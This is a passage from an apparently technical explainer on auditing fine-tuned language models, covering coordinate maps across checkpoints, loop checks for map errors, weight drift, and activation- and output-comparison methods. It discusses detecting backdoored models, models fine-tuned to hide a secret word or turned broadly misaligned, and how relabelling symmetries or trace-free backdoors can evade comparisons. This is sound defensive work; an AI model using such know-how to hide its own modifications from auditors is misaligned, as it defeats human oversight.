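| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1,500 steps | 60.3% | 91.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 200 steps | 70.8% | 88.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1,500 steps | 70.3% | 66.9% | 100% |

The initial map stayed correct throughout fine-tuning because training never moved a coordinate to another position. An auditor who can get the developer's record of any relabelling should use it instead of matching. Without a record, the next best option is to match the files from before fine-tuning, which recovered the correct map for all 18 pairs of runs.

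The averages don't show how much the results differ between kinds of pair. For Qwen runs on the same dataset with different seeds, composing maps recovered 91.0% of coordinates after 1,500 steps, while direct matching recovered only 43.9%. For runs on different datasets with the same seed, direct matching did better in six of nine pairs.

Too little text may also have hurt direct matching. The composed maps used about 500 tokens per step, far below the 36,000 or more needed for public descendants. In a gentler 200-step run of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 6,144 tokens, a single match between the first and last checkpoints recovered 99.2% of the coordinates. Saving a hundred checkpoints raised that by only 0.8 percentage points, to 100%.

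Feed-forward units were harder to track. Within single Qwen runs of 1,500 steps, composed maps recovered 72.6% of them on average, but the share ranged from 13.3% to 97.5% across runs.

### One bad step and how to find it

A weakness of composing maps is that an error in one carries through to the final result. If one map wrongly swaps coordinates 1 and 2, they will stay swapped unless a later map happens to make an error that reverses the swap.

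This is what went wrong with Llama. In the worst run, composed maps recovered 82.8% of the coordinates after 200 steps but only 0.29%, about six of 2,048, after 1,500. Sweeney traced the collapse to two maps. The map from step 308 to 310 misplaced 1,901 coordinates, and the map from step 314 to 316 misplaced 2,017. Of the 750 maps in the chain, 728 were completely correct, including 587 of the 592 after step 316.

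An auditor could have spotted these two without knowing the true answer, because it is hard to believe that two training steps moved nine-tenths of a model's coordinates when the steps before and after moved none. The sensible response is to refit the map with more text, or to match step 306 directly to step 318, skipping the steps in between.

Smaller errors are harder to notice, but checking closed loops of maps can help find them. If the checkpoints share a numbering, and mapping from checkpoint A to B to C and back to A turns coordinate 1 into coordinate 2, at least one of the three maps is wrong. Sweeney proves that a set of maps is compatible with a single shared numbering exactly when every loop returns each coordinate to itself with its original sign.

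A chain of maps has no loops, so it can't fail this test even if its maps are wrong. The auditor has to add maps that form loops with the chain. Short loops are best because matches between distant checkpoints are unreliable. In the same Qwen runs, matching the starting model directly to the final checkpoint recovered only 27.9% of coordinates after 1,500 steps. Composing each pair of consecutive maps and comparing the result with a direct map between the same two checkpoints would narrow an error down to a few checkpoints.

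Maps can pass this test and still be inaccurate. If we renumber one checkpoint's units at random and adjust all the maps to and from it to match, every loop still closes, but those maps no longer describe what training did. The auditor also needs to check the maps against held-out activations, or test whether a tool carried from one checkpoint to another still works.

### What weight drift can't show

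Once the auditor has removed movement along symmetries, the remaining drift does change the function, but it may do so only on inputs outside the normal range. Suppose a network computes relu(x) + relu(x − 10), and x normally lies between 0 and 5. Raising the first unit's outgoing weight by 0.1 changes ordinary outputs by up to 0.5. Raising the second unit's by the same amount changes the output only when x is above 10, for example by 9 when x is 100.

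A drift measurement can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one of the same size. The strongest directions of change give more information, but they mostly reflect whatever dominated the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on data that contained 20 to 50% backdoor examples. They warn that the share could be much smaller in a realistic attack, and the strongest directions might then reflect only the legitimate training. They haven't tested how quickly detection gets worse as the share falls.

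### Comparing activations

Running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text shows how much fine-tuning affects the computation on actual inputs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this called activation shift. It is the squared distance between the two models' activation vectors at the same token, after rescaling each vector to a standard length, divided by the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as switching to a different neutral prompt would.

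They measured it in models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, with 20 versions of each original model. The table gives the median shifts.

| Original model | Prompts about the secret-word game | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | 0.177 |

The shift was roughly three to five times as large on prompts related to the fine-tuning as on other prompts. An auditor who doesn't know what the fine-tuning was about would see only the smaller shift, and could wrongly conclude that little had changed.

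Other methods are meant to describe the change in words. The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between two models' activations over the first few tokens of ordinary texts. It converts that average into a list of related words, and adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the change. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder is trained to describe an activation well enough that a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

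Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared all three methods on versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on harmful advice. An AI agent used each method's output to work out what the fine-tuning had taught the models, and its answers were graded from 1 to 5. In the baseline, the agent saw no activations but could send the models up to five prompts.

| Subject of the training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Prompts only |
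|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens did best on average and needs no training, so it is a reasonable first choice. But three models are too few to settle the ranking, and the oracle did better on financial advice. The baseline was also weak, because it used only five prompts and a real auditor could ask thousands of questions.

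Crosscoders learn one dictionary of directions for the original and fine-tuned models together, so an auditor can look for entries that only the fine-tuned model uses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning by prioritizing directions that change between the models. On ten test models with 1 to 9 billion weights, it outperformed methods based on ordinary sparse autoencoders and matched methods that don't use them.

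The number of new entries in a crosscoder is a poor measure of drift. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that a crosscoder can list a concept as new when the original model already represents it through a combination of other entries. Some apparent differences between the models therefore come from how the crosscoder was trained. New entries may also reflect the text used for the comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a way to address this by training the dictionary in stages, changing the text at one stage and the model at another.

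Activation methods are unaffected by some symmetries but not others. Shuffling the feed-forward units leaves the residual stream unchanged, so it didn't hide Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoor from activation comparisons. Relabelling the residual stream would affect these comparisons. If a coordinate has the value 5 in both models and someone flips its sign in one of them, subtraction gives a difference of 10 even though the model's function hasn't changed. The auditor would have to align the residual streams first.

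Comparing outputs avoids the problem, because a symmetry can't change them. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this by ranking the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text. But output and activation comparisons can miss a backdoor trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend also using weight-based methods.
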